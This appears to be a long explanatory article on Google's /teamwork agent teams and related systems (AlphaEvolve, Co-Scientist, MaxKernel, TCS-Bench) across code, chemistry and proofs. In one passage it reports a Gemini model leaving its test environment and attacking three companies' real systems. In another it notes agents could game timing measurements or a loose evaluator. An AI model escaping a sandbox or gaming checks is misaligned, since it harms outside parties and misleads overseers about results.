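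The Linux distribution Ubuntu provides some evidence of how switching to Rust affects security. In version 26.10, basic commands such as `cp` and `mv`, which copy and move files, are written in Rust. Botmonster Tech reports that Ubuntu's Rust tools have had 44 security advisories, none of them for memory bugs. Rust seems to have prevented the memory errors it was designed to prevent, but many other errors remained. For example, a copying command might check that a file is safe to overwrite, but another program could swap the file before the copying starts. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, is open to Rust but says that it won't fix logic errors.

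### Faster code in Eigen and ParlayHash

Google says that the teams' improvements to two widely available software projects, Eigen and ParlayHash, "landed upstream", meaning that they became part of the projects' main code. The changes had to satisfy the projects' maintainers. Eigen is a C++ library for calculations with vectors and matrices. ParlayHash provides hash tables, which let a program find stored items quickly, and is designed for many threads to use a table at once.

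| Library | Change | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Eigen | SIMD fast paths | No figure |
| ParlayHash | Faster insertion, less memory | Twice as many insertions in the same time; 25% less memory |

A maintainer who accepts an unreadable change will have to repair it later, so a maintainer's approval is some evidence that the code is easy to maintain, which tests don't measure. In Eigen's case the approval isn't fully independent, since Google engineers have long been among the library's maintainers.

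Google's short post doesn't identify the commits (the recorded changes in a project's public history), which makes the results harder to check. A commit would show how much code the agents changed, and any linked public discussion could show what the maintainers asked them to correct. The later history would show whether anyone had to undo the change.

The ParlayHash figures also omit lookup speed. Many programs look up items far more often than they add them, so slower lookups could make such a program slower overall, even with faster insertions. Lookups may not have slowed down, though. More of a smaller table fits in the processor's cache, which often speeds up lookups too.

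A fast path is code that handles a common case more quickly, while the program keeps its general code for everything else. Maintainers then have two pieces of code that should do the same thing. With decimal numbers, even two correct versions can give slightly different results, because computers round after each step. For example, the usual 64-bit format can't store 10¹⁶ + 1, so adding 1 to 10¹⁶ gives 10¹⁶ again. Adding 1 twice therefore changes nothing, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding the 2 gives 10¹⁶ + 2.

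SIMD code often adds numbers in a different order, which can slightly change the result. A test of Eigen therefore can't always require identical output, as a test of a video decoder can. Someone has to decide how much difference to allow, and if the limit is too loose, a real error can pass.

### Finding and fixing bugs

A bug is in one way easier to confirm than a correct conversion, because a single input that makes the program fail is enough. A convincing repair also needs a test that fails before the change and passes afterwards, while all the older tests still pass. For an open-source program, the maintainers also judge whether the repair fixes the cause or only hides the symptom when they decide whether to accept it.

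There is less public detail about the teams' work on bugs. Cornelißen, for example, describes the two conversions from the November post but no individual bug, so readers can't check how a team confirmed or repaired one. According to Antipov, Google presented its Argon model as able to find, confirm and repair critical security flaws by itself, and first gave access to vetted specialists through a programme called Fairwind. This claim about Argon's abilities doesn't document any bugs that /teamwork has fixed.

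Searching for security flaws also carries a risk that converting a video decoder doesn't, because an agent may have to attack a running system to confirm a flaw. Antipov reports that in September a Gemini model left its test environment during a cybersecurity trial and attacked three companies' real systems, which it had mistaken for part of the exercise. A team that searches for flaws therefore needs an environment where its agents can't reach anyone else's computers.

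## What have the teams done in chemistry and machine-learning engineering?

In chemistry, a team of 30 agents worked out the structures of molecules from their spectra. Its first answer was exactly right 95% of the time, according to 雷峰网. In machine-learning engineering, Google Research links its November announcement to work on graphs with a trillion edges and on faster code for Google's AI chips. Google DeepMind's drug-discovery demonstrations in Antigravity are separate from both and use packaged tools and databases.

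### Identifying a molecule from its spectrum

A chemist who heats two substances together can't see which molecules have formed. Finding out is one of the central tasks of chemistry, as *Artificial intelligence evaluates chemical spectra in minutes* explains. Knowing the number of atoms of each kind isn't enough, because the same atoms can join in different ways. Ten carbon atoms and 22 hydrogen atoms can form 75 different molecules, while 20 carbon atoms and 42 hydrogen atoms can form 366,319, even without counting mirror images separately.

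In nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), the chemist puts the sample in a strong magnetic field and sends radio waves through it. The nuclei of the hydrogen atoms respond at slightly different frequencies, depending on which atoms are nearby. The spectrum shows these responses as signals on a scale in parts per million (ppm), and the area under each signal shows how many hydrogen atoms produced it. Here are three molecules that all consist of three carbon, six hydrogen and two oxygen atoms, with approximate values:

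| Molecule | Arrangement | Signals in ppm (hydrogen atoms) |
|---|---|---|
| Methyl acetate | CH₃–CO–O–CH₃ | 2.1 (3), 3.7 (3) |
| Ethyl formate | H–CO–O–CH₂–CH₃ | 1.3 (3), 4.2 (2), 8.1 (1) |
| Propanoic acid | CH₃–CH₂–CO–OH | 1.2 (3), 2.4 (2), about 11 (1) |

If the sample gives signals at 1.3, 4.2 and 8.0 ppm, it is ethyl formate. The first signal alone wouldn't identify it, because propanoic acid has one in almost the same place. A large molecule can have dozens of signals, many of them overlapping, and too many possible structures to list in a table.

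Agents can work out a molecule's structure by searching through candidates. *NMR Elucidation as an Agentic Search Problem, Not a Modeling Problem* (2026) describes a system, unconnected with Google's, that starts with a measured spectrum and the molecular formula. It works out which structural features the spectrum requires, generates candidate molecules and checks them against the spectrum. *Multi-Agent Closed-Loop Reasoning for Organic Structure Elucidation from Multimodal Spectra* (2026) describes another system, whose agents predict the hydrogen, carbon and infrared spectra that each candidate would produce and score how well they match the measured ones.

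Google's agents had NMR spectra and what 雷峰网 calls a physics-constrained simulator. The simulator probably predicted a spectrum for each candidate structure and ruled out physically impossible ones, but 雷峰网 doesn't explain how it worked.

The 95% is a "top-1 exact match" score, a strict measure that counts only cases where the team's first choice is the right molecule. Answering "propanoic acid" for ethyl formate scores nothing, even though the two contain the same atoms. Somebody must already have known the answers to calculate the score, and 雷峰网's account of the result mentions no new laboratory measurement. For a molecule that nobody has identified before, a chemist would still want a new measurement, for example by making the proposed molecule by a reliable route and comparing its spectrum with that of the unknown.

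雷峰网 gives the score as a percentage without reporting the number of molecules tested, their size or the origin of the spectra, all of which affect how impressive it is. If the agents identified 19 molecules out of 20, their true success rate could be anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%. If they identified 950 out of 1,000, it would be between about 93% and 96%. If the test spectra came from a simulator like the one the agents used, the simulators' errors would largely cancel out, and the score would be weak evidence of how well the agents identify real samples.

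Some molecules are also impossible to tell apart this way. The two mirror-image forms of carvone smell different, one of spearmint and the other of caraway, but they have the same NMR spectrum in an ordinary solvent. A test that counts mirror images as different molecules needs some other information to separate them.

### Why a high score is weaker than a proof

A simulator only approximates nature, so even the right molecule's predicted spectrum won't quite match the measured one. Suppose each wrong candidate has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of matching better than the right one. If the agents try 100 wrong candidates, there is about a 10% chance that at least one will match better. If they try 3,000, the chance is about 95%. Past a certain point, trying more candidates makes the agents more likely to choose a wrong one, unless they have further evidence, such as a second kind of spectrum,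 to rule out accidental matches.

Lean doesn't have this weakness, because its check is just as strict after 3,000 failed attempts, and people can judge the formal statement by reading it. In chemistry, somebody has to check the simulator's assumptions against real substances, and a simulator that matches one family of molecules well may not match another.

The problem is worse when agents design a molecule than when they identify one. A spectrum is a measurement of the actual substance, but a new design can't be measured until somebody makes it. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, Claude models designed proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded with 14, but only 22% to 35% of the individual designs worked, and it took laboratory tests to find out which.

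### Science Skills and the drug-discovery demonstrations

Science Skills are packages that let an agent in Antigravity use scientific tools and databases. Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026) presents them as a way to automate complex research procedures. The bundle covers more than 30 life-science databases and tools, according to Pulse 2.0's *Google Reveals Gemini For Science*. They include UniProt, a catalogue of proteins, and the AlphaFold Database, which holds predicted protein shapes. A user could presumably combine these skills with /teamwork, which affects how many agents there are and which agents check which.

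**Antimicrobial peptides (October 15).** A peptide is a short chain of amino acids, and some bacteria make peptides that kill other bacteria. *Google Antigravity: Accelerating Antimicrobial Peptide Search* (Tian, Bileschi and colleagues, 2026) presents Antigravity as a way to find and rank new peptides of this kind in hours. The search relies on ProtNLM, a Google model that predicts what a protein does from its amino acid sequence. ProtNLM can therefore help with the millions of UniProt entries that nobody has studied.

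The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *谷歌Antigravity平台加速抗菌肽新药研发* (2026), describes a researcher and an agent sharing one session. The researcher sets the biological goal and the strategy, and the agent searches databases, analyses structures and summarises the literature. The article doesn't mention a team of agents. The researchers found one new candidate antimicrobial peptide, which the software predicts will work against bacteria that infect the airways. Laboratory tests were still under way in mid-October.

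A University of Pennsylvania project shows what testing may lie ahead for Google's candidate, which is at the start of the process. The Penn researchers used a different model to search 19.3 million protein fragments, as AZoLifeSciences' *Penn Study Uses AI to Discover Prion-Based Antibiotics* (2026) reports. The model predicted that 1,179 of them would kill bacteria, and the team tested 75 of the most promising. According to de la Fuente Lab's *Deep learning reveals antimicrobial peptides within prions*, 16 of the active peptides caused no measurable harm to red blood cells or other cells at the highest concentrations tested. The researchers tried two of the strongest peptides on infected mice, and a single dose of either worked about as well as an existing antibiotic.

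**Cheminformatics (November 3).** Cheminformatics is the use of computers to store, search and compare molecules. In *Agentic Cheminformatics with Google Antigravity*, Tsangalidou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a set of Cheminformatics Skills to search for compounds and propose new "rigidified macrocycles". According to IT之家's *谷歌推出化学信息学智能体加速药物研发* (2026), the skills also help search the literature.

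A macrocycle is a molecule whose atoms form a large ring. A floppy ring might spend only 1% of its time in the shape that fits a target protein. In a simple model, stiffening the ring so that it spends half its time in that shape could make it bind up to 50 times as strongly. But if the stiffened shape is slightly wrong, the molecule may hardly bind at all, so the prediction needs testing. Tsangalidou and colleagues credit the idea to Antigravity and the skills, not to an agent team. The proposal isn't evidence that anyone has made the molecule.

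**Mass spectrometry (November 25).** *Identifying Molecules with Mass Spec Skills for Antigravity* (Brunck, Ganscha and colleagues, 2026) combines Gemini with established software for interpreting tandem mass spectra. A tandem mass spectrometer weighs a molecule, breaks it up and weighs the pieces. The pieces can distinguish molecules that weigh the same, such as methyl acetate, which can leave a piece of mass 43, and propanoic acid, which can leave one of mass 57. The NMR team also identifies molecules, and the 95% score is for that team's work rather than for these skills.

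Faster searches will produce more candidates than laboratories can easily test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

### Graphs with a trillion edges

Machine-learning engineering should be easier to check than drug discovery, because a computer can run the finished code and time it. Google Research's announcement links to an Antigravity post about Gemini 4 Argon, trillion-edge graphs and TPU kernels. The announcement's summary gives no baseline, speed-up or method of measurement for either kind of work, so the word "faster" is hard to interpret.

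A graph in this sense is a set of points, called nodes, joined by links, called edges. A shop could use one to record which customers bought which products. If a program stores each edge as two eight-byte numbers, a trillion edges take up 16 terabytes. That is more than most servers can hold in memory, so the program has to spread the graph over many machines.

Methods that work well on small graphs can become useless at this size. Comparing every edge with every other would take about 5 × 10²³ comparisons. A computer cluster making 10¹⁵ comparisons a second would need about 16 years.

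Communication between the machines is another obstacle. To find out which nodes belong to the same connected group, a program can number the nodes, then repeatedly replace each node's number with the lowest among itself and its neighbours until nothing changes. In a chain of six nodes with the lowest number at one end, that number takes five rounds to reach the other end. If the program sends an eight-byte number in both directions along every edge, each round on a trillion edges moves 16 terabytes of data. An algorithm that needs fewer rounds can save much time. Adding machines can too, so a fair comparison uses the same hardware before and after.

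Agents can compare a new graph program with a slow, trusted one on small graphs, but some faults appear only at full size. A 32-bit whole number can't go higher than about 4.3 billion, so a program that counts edges with one would pass every test on a graph with a million edges and fail on one with a trillion.

### TPU kernels

A kernel on a TPU, Google's AI chip, is a small program that runs one heavy calculation. It is unrelated to an operating-system kernel such as Zircon. Someone who writes a TPU kernel decides in detail how data moves through the chip. In May, Google had agents reproduce AlphaZero. They also used TPUs, but through libraries that leave most of the low-level work to a compiler.

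Moving data often takes longer than calculating with it. Suppose a model applies three simple operations to a billion numbers of two bytes each. If each operation reads all the numbers from memory and writes them back, the chip moves 12 gigabytes. A kernel that does all three operations in one pass moves only 4. On a chip that moves 1,000 gigabytes a second, the time falls from 12 milliseconds to 4.

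However, compilers already make simple improvements like this one automatically. If the compiler's version takes 5 milliseconds, an agent's 4-millisecond kernel is three times as fast as the naive program but only 1.25 times as fast as what a programmer would get without an agent. A company could accurately report either figure.

The timing itself can also go wrong. In JAX, Google's library for this kind of work, a call can return before the chip has finished:

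```python
kernel(x).block_until_ready()   # first call also compiles, so don't time it

start = perf_counter()
y = kernel(x)                   # may return while the chip is still working
too_short = perf_counter() - start
y.block_until_ready()

start = perf_counter()
kernel(x).block_until_ready()   # waits for the result
real_time = perf_counter() - start
```

Agents trying to reduce the first measurement could succeed without making a kernel any faster. They could also gain speed by rounding numbers more coarsely, so someone has to set a limit on the error, as with the changes to Eigen.

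Google has published figures for MaxKernel, a separate multi-agent system that rewrites TPU kernels using feedback from the compiler. Voss (2026) reports in *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x* that MaxKernel's versions of eight production kernels were on average 2.32 times as fast as the human-written ones. On JaxBench, a set of 50 test tasks, the average speedup was 1.58x. These are strong results, since engineers' production code is a fairly demanding baseline, but they are not evidence about /teamwork.

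Both averages are geometric means, the root of the speed-ups multiplied together. Two kernels that became 1.2 and 4.5 times as fast would also average 2.32, so a typical user may gain much less than the headline figure. The gain for a whole program is even smaller. If a kernel accounts for 30% of a training run and becomes 2.32 times as fast, the run takes about 17% less time.

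## How does /teamwork differ from AlphaEvolve and Co-Scientist?

AlphaEvolve improves programs that a computer can score, Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses for scientists to test, and /teamwork tries to deliver a finished proof or codebase. In all three, Gemini models propose answers, something judges them, and the better ones lead to new proposals. The systems differ most in how they judge an answer.

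### AlphaEvolve: change a program, score it, repeat

Google announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025 as a coding agent for problems whose solutions a computer can check automatically. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), it keeps a database of programs that all try to solve the same problem, and repeats four steps:

1. It selects some of the programs and puts them into a prompt.
2. Gemini models propose changes to the code. The faster Flash model supplies a wide range of ideas, and the stronger Pro model supplies deeper ones.
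3. An evaluator runs each new version and gives it a score.
4. The new versions go into the database, where their scores affect which programs it selects next.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection. The model mutates the programs, and the evaluator, which the user normally writes, determines which ones survive.

The user also writes a seed program that runs but solves the problem badly, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, explain that the evaluator runs on the user's side, where the user's software fetches candidate programs from Google, tests them and sends back the scores. Gemini therefore has no access to the evaluator's files, whereas an agent in a /teamwork project may have access to the tests used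 to judge its work.

The best-known result from 2025 is a way of multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. Saving one multiplication matters more for large matrices, because a program can apply the method to blocks within blocks. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, the total falls from about 282 million (49⁵) to about 255 million (48⁵).

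AlphaEvolve also found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central one without overlapping, which was a record at the time. Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in 20%.

*CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system built on the same idea, matched or surpassed AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Google has since put more emphasis on practical uses. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system improved a model that plans the flow of power through an electricity grid, raising the share of cases in which the model found a workable plan from 14% to more than 88%.

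### Why the score is hard to write

A good score has to include everything the user cares about. The online shop Coolblue used AlphaEvolve to improve its 28-day forecasts of customer demand. The score combined the accuracy for the first week with the accuracy for the whole period, and strongly penalised forecasts that were too low. AlphaEvolve could take the risk of empty shelves into account only because somebody at Coolblue had included that penalty. It reduced the forecasting error by more than 5% in 200 rounds.

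People often discover such requirements only after seeing a bad result. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

The evaluator's speed also limits the search. The payments company Klarna tested nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks, about 12 an hour, and doubled the speed of a machine-learning pipeline. If each test had taken an hour and Klarna had run them one at a time, it could have tested only 504 programs in that time.

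### Co-Scientist: rank hypotheses by debate

Google announced Co-Scientist in 2025. Its agents judge claims that no program can score, such as the claim that a certain drug would slow leukaemia, before scientists spend time and money on experiments. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, and *Nature* published their work on May 19, 2026.

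A scientist states a research goal and any constraints in ordinary language, and can add ideas or feedback later. A supervisor agent then divides the work among six kinds of agent:

| Agent | Job |
|---|---|
| Generation | Proposes hypotheses based on published research |
| Proximity | Groups similar hypotheses, so the search covers different ideas |
| Reflection | Reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty |
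| Ranking | Compares hypotheses in pairs, partly through simulated debates |
| Evolution | Combines and improves the highest-ranked hypotheses |
| Meta-review | Looks for lessons across the debates and writes the final proposal |

According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), most of the computation goes into checking hypotheses, including against scientific literature and data. Improved hypotheses then enter the tournament too.

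The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. In the standard formula, a hypothesis with rating *A* beats one with rating *B* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

A lead of 200 points therefore means a 76% chance of winning. After each comparison, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, with a larger change if the result was a surprise. The calculation uses no laboratory results. A rating measures how well a hypothesis does in comparisons judged by a model, so a false hypothesis that sounds convincing can rise to the top.

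Gottweis and colleagues found that, on average across 203 research goals, the ratings kept improving as Co-Scientist ran longer. They also asked biomedical experts to rank four AI systems' answers on 11 goals. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, but this was a narrow lead, since the average across all four systems must have been 2.5 if there were no ties.

### What happened in the laboratory

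The experiments are better evidence. Co-Scientist chose candidate drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia from a list of 2,300 approved drugs. Cancer specialists selected five of its top 30 candidates to test on cells, and three worked. One of the three, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in a trial with leukaemia patients who had had many other treatments. Co-Scientist proposed giving it earlier in the disease, which a test on cells can't evaluate.

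The researchers then asked for candidates that nobody had tested against this leukaemia. Experts again chose three, and one of them, KIRA6, had a clear effect. The table shows the concentration, in nanomoles per litre, that halved the cells' growth. A lower number means a more potent drug.

| Cells | Concentration of KIRA6 |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (control, not this leukaemia) | 180 |
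| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference in sensitivity between KG-1a and the control cells. But two of the four leukaemia lines were less sensitive than the control, so a dose strong enough to treat them would probably harm other cells first. At best, KIRA6 is a candidate for some forms of the disease.

Researchers also tested Co-Scientist on a question they had already answered but not published, about how certain mobile pieces of bacterial DNA spread among so many species. Within two days, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that these pieces use the tails of different viruses that infect bacteria. This is impressive, though the researchers had chosen a question they knew had a good answer.

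### The three systems side by side

| | AlphaEvolve | Co-Scientist | /teamwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it searches | Programs | Hypotheses and research plans | Whole proofs or codebases |
| What judges a candidate | The user's evaluator | Agents' reviews and debates, then an experiment | Critics, tests, simulators or a proof checker |
| What the user supplies | A seed program and an evaluator | A research goal, constraints and feedback | A goal, its scope and the conditions for success |
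| What comes out | A better program | Ranked hypotheses and a research proposal | A proof, a program or other finished work |
| Length of a run | Three weeks at Klarna | Two days for the bacterial DNA question | 12 hours for the operating system, two weeks for Zircon |
| Who has access | Google Cloud customers | Researchers through Google Labs, and selected companies | Paying Antigravity users |

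Cornelißen reports that 10,000 academics can apply for six months of free access to Antigravity's highest tier.

### One task for all three

Suppose, for example, that someone wants to place as many points as possible on a 4×4 grid with no three in a straight line, and to prove that no larger set exists.

**AlphaEvolve** needs a seed program and a score. The seed program could go through the grid row by row and add each point unless it would complete a line of three. It gets six points. If AlphaEvolve changes the order in which the program tries the points, it can reach eight:

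```
Seed program: 6        Different order: 8

X X . .                . X X .
X X . .                X . . X
. . . X                X . . X
. . X .                . X X .
```

The user might write this evaluator, in which each point is a row number and a column number:

```python
from itertools import combinations

def score(points):
    for (r1, c1), (r2, c2), (r3, c3) in combinations(points, 3):
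        if (r2 - r1) * (c3 - c1) == (r3 - r1) * (c2 - c1):
            return 0              # three points on a line
    return len(points)
```

It doesn't check that the points are on the grid, so a program could place 100 points along a curve extending far beyond the grid and score 100. Once the user fixes this, the score stops rising at eight. That doesn't prove that nine points are impossible, because the score would also stop rising if the search had got stuck. Similarly, AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres proves that at least 593 fit, but it doesn't rule out 594.

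**Co-Scientist** could work from the question alone. It might propose that on every square grid, at least one of the largest sets looks the same after a quarter turn. The eight points above do, so this idea could win many debates. Somebody still has to test it, and here the experiment is a calculation. On a 5×5 grid, ten points are possible:

```
X X . . .
X . . X .
. . . X X
. X X . .
. . X . X
```

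Ten is also the maximum, because each of the five rows can hold only two points. But a set that looks the same after a quarter turn consists of groups of four points, sometimes with the centre point as well. It can have eight or nine points, but not ten, so the hypothesis is false.

/teamwork has to produce a proof as well as an arrangement of points. On the 4×4 grid, three points in one row would form a line, so each row holds at most two points and the whole grid at most eight. The arrangement above has eight, so eight is the maximum. Lean can check both the arrangement and the proof of the upper bound.

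A harder problem might need a 50-page proof. The team's user would have much less reason to trust it unless somebody translated it into Lean.

The three systems could also share such a task. According to Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, programmers can call AlphaEvolve from Antigravity as a skill. Some agents in a team could presumably use it to look for large sets while others work on the proof. The mathematician Terence Tao describes a similar division of labour between AlphaEvolve and people in a comment that Google DeepMind published. He says quick searches for counterexamples and extreme cases improve mathematicians' intuition and help them find rigorous proofs.

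### What /teamwork has in common with the older systems

/teamwork combines automatic evaluation, as in AlphaEvolve, with critics and competing proposals, as in Co-Scientist. It uses them differently, partly because a proof is harder to improve step by step than a program with a score. In the grid example, AlphaEvolve can detect partial progress because the score rises from six to seven before it reaches eight. A Lean check of a whole theorem only passes or fails, so a proof that lacks one lemma fails just as an empty one does. A team therefore needs critics to judge unfinished work.

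Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses and develops the winners, whereas /teamwork's Long Proof pattern merges strategies. It can therefore keep a useful lemma from a strategy that would have lost every debate in Co-Scientist.

In their paper on Lehmer's problem, Chervonyi and colleagues classify AlphaEvolve as "closed-loop code evolution". They think its main limitation is that somebody has to write the evaluator in advance and it then stays the same. In their own project, the agent helped build the evaluator, and the researchers changed the search as they learned more.

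One of their methods shows why a fixed score can be a problem. They evolved a population of polynomials towards low Mahler measures, and multiples of Lehmer's record polynomial soon began to take over. These scored well without being new, so the researchers had to add a penalty for polynomials divisible by a known low-degree polynomial.

The comparison is less helpful for Co-Scientist because Chervonyi and colleagues group it with systems for formal proofs, such as Google's geometry program AlphaGeometry. Co-Scientist doesn't write formal proofs, and they cite it in their introduction for biomedical hypotheses. The comparison also leaves out /teamwork, and its entry for Antigravity covers only the researchers' own project.

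### Gemini for Science

Google offers the two older systems to scientists through Gemini for Science, a collection that it launched on May 19, 2026, the day it released the preview of /teamwork. Kohli and Matias, in *Gemini for Science*, describe three experimental tools:

- **Hypothesis Generation** uses Co-Scientist. It helps a researcher define a problem, runs the tournament and adds links to sources for its claims.
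- **Computational Discovery** uses AlphaEvolve and another system, Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). It writes and scores thousands of versions of a program, for example to forecast solar power or the spread of a disease.
- **Literature Insights** uses NotebookLM, Google's tool for working with documents. It searches scientific papers and arranges the findings in tables.

Google Research says ERA also improves code to raise a score, but does so with tree search. This method treats versions of a program as branches and can return to an earlier one when a line of changes stops helping. Google Research has used ERA to forecast hospital admissions for respiratory illnesses and the seasonal flow of water into California's rivers.

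Researchers had to register their interest in the three tools, and Google said it would open access gradually. Three weeks later, *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems* (Meares, 2026) still described access to Co-Scientist through Hypothesis Generation as forthcoming. Some organisations, including the drug company Daiichi Sankyo and the US national laboratories, had a separate preview.

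AlphaEvolve became available to businesses separately, through Google Cloud. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced a private preview that began in December 2025, and Google Cloud opened AlphaEvolve to all customers on July 9, 2026. /teamwork isn't one of the three tools on Google Labs. It is connected to the collection through Antigravity, where scientists can also use the Science Skills that Google launched with Gemini for Science.

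## Does a team do better than one agent, and what does it cost?

Google doesn't appear to have tested a /teamwork team against a single agent with the same computing budget, so it is hard to say how much using a team helps. Related experiments suggest that teams help when a job splits into fairly independent parts and a right answer is easy to recognise. When the parts are tightly connected, repeatedly revising a single answer can work better. Google hasn't published the cost of any of its November projects.

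### What a fair test needs

A fair test would give one agent and a team the same model, the same tools and the same total budget. Published comparisons most often fail to match the budget, because a team usually uses far more computation. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem in one attempt, 240 independent attempts give it a 91% chance of at least one correct proof, without any teamwork. The single agent should therefore be free to spend the whole budget on longer reasoning, more attempts or repeated revision. It should also have to choose one answer to submit, since a correct proof hidden among 239 wrong ones is of little use.

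"The same budget" can mean several things, since two systems can make the same number of model calls but process very different numbers of tokens. A team may also be worth using for its speed alone. If ten agents finish in a day what would take one agent a week, some users will pay for the extra tokens.

### Google's result on TCS-Bench

Google said in August that Gemini 3.7 Flash with a team of agents had scored 71% on TCS-Bench, the set of 300 theorems on which its researchers tested Stellar Colosseum. Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues (*TCS-Bench*, 2026) took the theorems from papers at three leading conferences, removed the proofs and supplied the definitions and earlier results that a model would need. They could make a task harder by hiding a lemma, so that the model had to find and prove it too. A cheaper Gemini model compares each answer with the published proof four times, and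 the answer counts as correct if it is approved at least three times.

| System | Theorems proved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91 | 30.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Deep Think | 156 | 52% |
| Colosseum with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 162 | 54% |
| Colosseum with Gemini 3.7 Flash | 165 | 55% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro | 204 | 68% |
| Colosseum, choosing between its Pro and Flash proofs | 213 | 71% |

The 71% score took two full Colosseum runs, one of them with Gemini 3.1 Pro. With Flash alone, Colosseum scored 55%. The lead over GPT-5.6 Pro is only nine theorems, which could be chance. The two systems also use different companies' models, as well as working differently.

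The rows for Gemini 3.1 Pro are more informative because the model stays the same. Colosseum raised its score from 30.3% to 54%, but one round of Colosseum takes at least about 240 model calls at the settings Lin and colleagues describe, whereas the plain model answered once. Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons for longer, proved only six fewer theorems than Colosseum. Paparas and colleagues don't publish either system's compute budget, but the small difference suggests that much of Colosseum's gain comes from extra computation rather than from how it divides the work.

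A token budget can strongly affect a score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 proved only about 33% of the theorems, but on 162 of them it reached its limit of 128,000 tokens before giving an answer. It proved about 71% of those it finished. These were probably easier than average, so with a larger budget it might have scored well below 71%, but it would almost certainly have scored above 33%.

Paparas and colleagues also say that 72.3% of the theorems were proved in at least one of the two Colosseum runs, while the later Colosseum paper gives 77.3%. The later figure seems more plausible, because the earlier one would mean that Colosseum's critics chose the correct proof in 103 of the 107 cases where only one was right, which is better than their measured accuracy would suggest.

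### Experiments with more equal budgets

*TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Amazon researchers, comes closer to a fair test. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for every role and tried four ways of organising the work on 398 theorems. Each method had the same tools and the same opportunities to call the model. Three GPT-5.5 reviewers then judged the final proofs by majority vote.

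| Method | Accepted in one run | Accepted in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| A prover revises its proof after a verifier's comments | 15.1% | 21.1% |
| Split the theorem into smaller claims first | 18.3% | 23.4% |
| Split it and search through a tree of possible claims | 19.3% | 24.1% |
| A planner keeps revising a full outline of lemmas | 18.1% | 25.4% |

The first method most resembles a single agent, and the last most resembles Google's Long Proof pattern. Splitting the theorem helped, but only by about 13 theorems out of 398 in one run. When Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same proofs, the other three methods still beat the first over five runs, but the tree search fell behind, with 84 theorems to simple splitting's 96.

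Although the number of calls was equal, a run with the planner used an average of 69 million tokens in a sample of ten theorems, compared with 31 million for the tree search. Over five runs, the planner proved only five more theorems. A customer who pays by the token might reasonably prefer one of the simpler methods.

Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, gave the strongest member of a three-agent team roughly the whole team's computing budget. These are the average scores on five mathematics and physics benchmarks:

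| Set-up | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Strongest member alone | 48.8% |
| Strongest member with about the team's budget | 58.7% |
| Perfect choice among the members' separate answers | 59.0% |
| Team | 66.7% |

The extra budget accounts for 9.9 of the team's 17.9-point advantage. The other eight points may not all come from teamwork, because the team combined three models with different strengths (o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3). Pappu and colleagues chose these fairly old models because newer ones score too close to 100% on several of the tests.

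Some answers did come from the agents' discussion. On one competition problem, all three agents gave wrong answers at first. Then o3-mini supplied the central idea but made a counting error, DeepSeek corrected the count, and Claude checked the reasoning. A team of ten Claude agents, or a /teamwork team with Gemini in every role, might lack this mix of strengths.

A second team, which worked on general knowledge and logic, had more trouble choosing the right answer. It produced at least one right answer to 87.9% of the questions but submitted a right one for only 72.8%. Across all eight benchmarks, the team's advantage was largest where it could best tell right reasoning from wrong. This supports Google's emphasis on falsifiers such as Lean and test suites, which make right answers easier to recognise.

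### The water-wave study

In *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations*, Zhou, Wadekar and Zaldarriaga (2026) report a larger difference between single agents and teams. They asked agents for a formula that gives the strength of the interaction among any number of waves on deep water. The agents had a program that calculates the exact value for any allowed set of frequencies, so they could test every guess.

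The formula is hard to find because it changes from one range of frequencies to another. A simple example of such a formula is |*x* − *y*|, which equals *x* − *y* when *x* is larger and *y* − *x* when *y* is larger. The agents had to find all the boundaries between ranges and combine the pieces into one formula.

None of six single agents managed this without a hint, although all of them found part of the answer. OpenAI's Codex 5.5 came close. In a simple case, the right formula is

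*U*² − (*U* − *x*₁)² − (*U* − *x*₂)² + (*U* − *x*₁ − *x*₂)²

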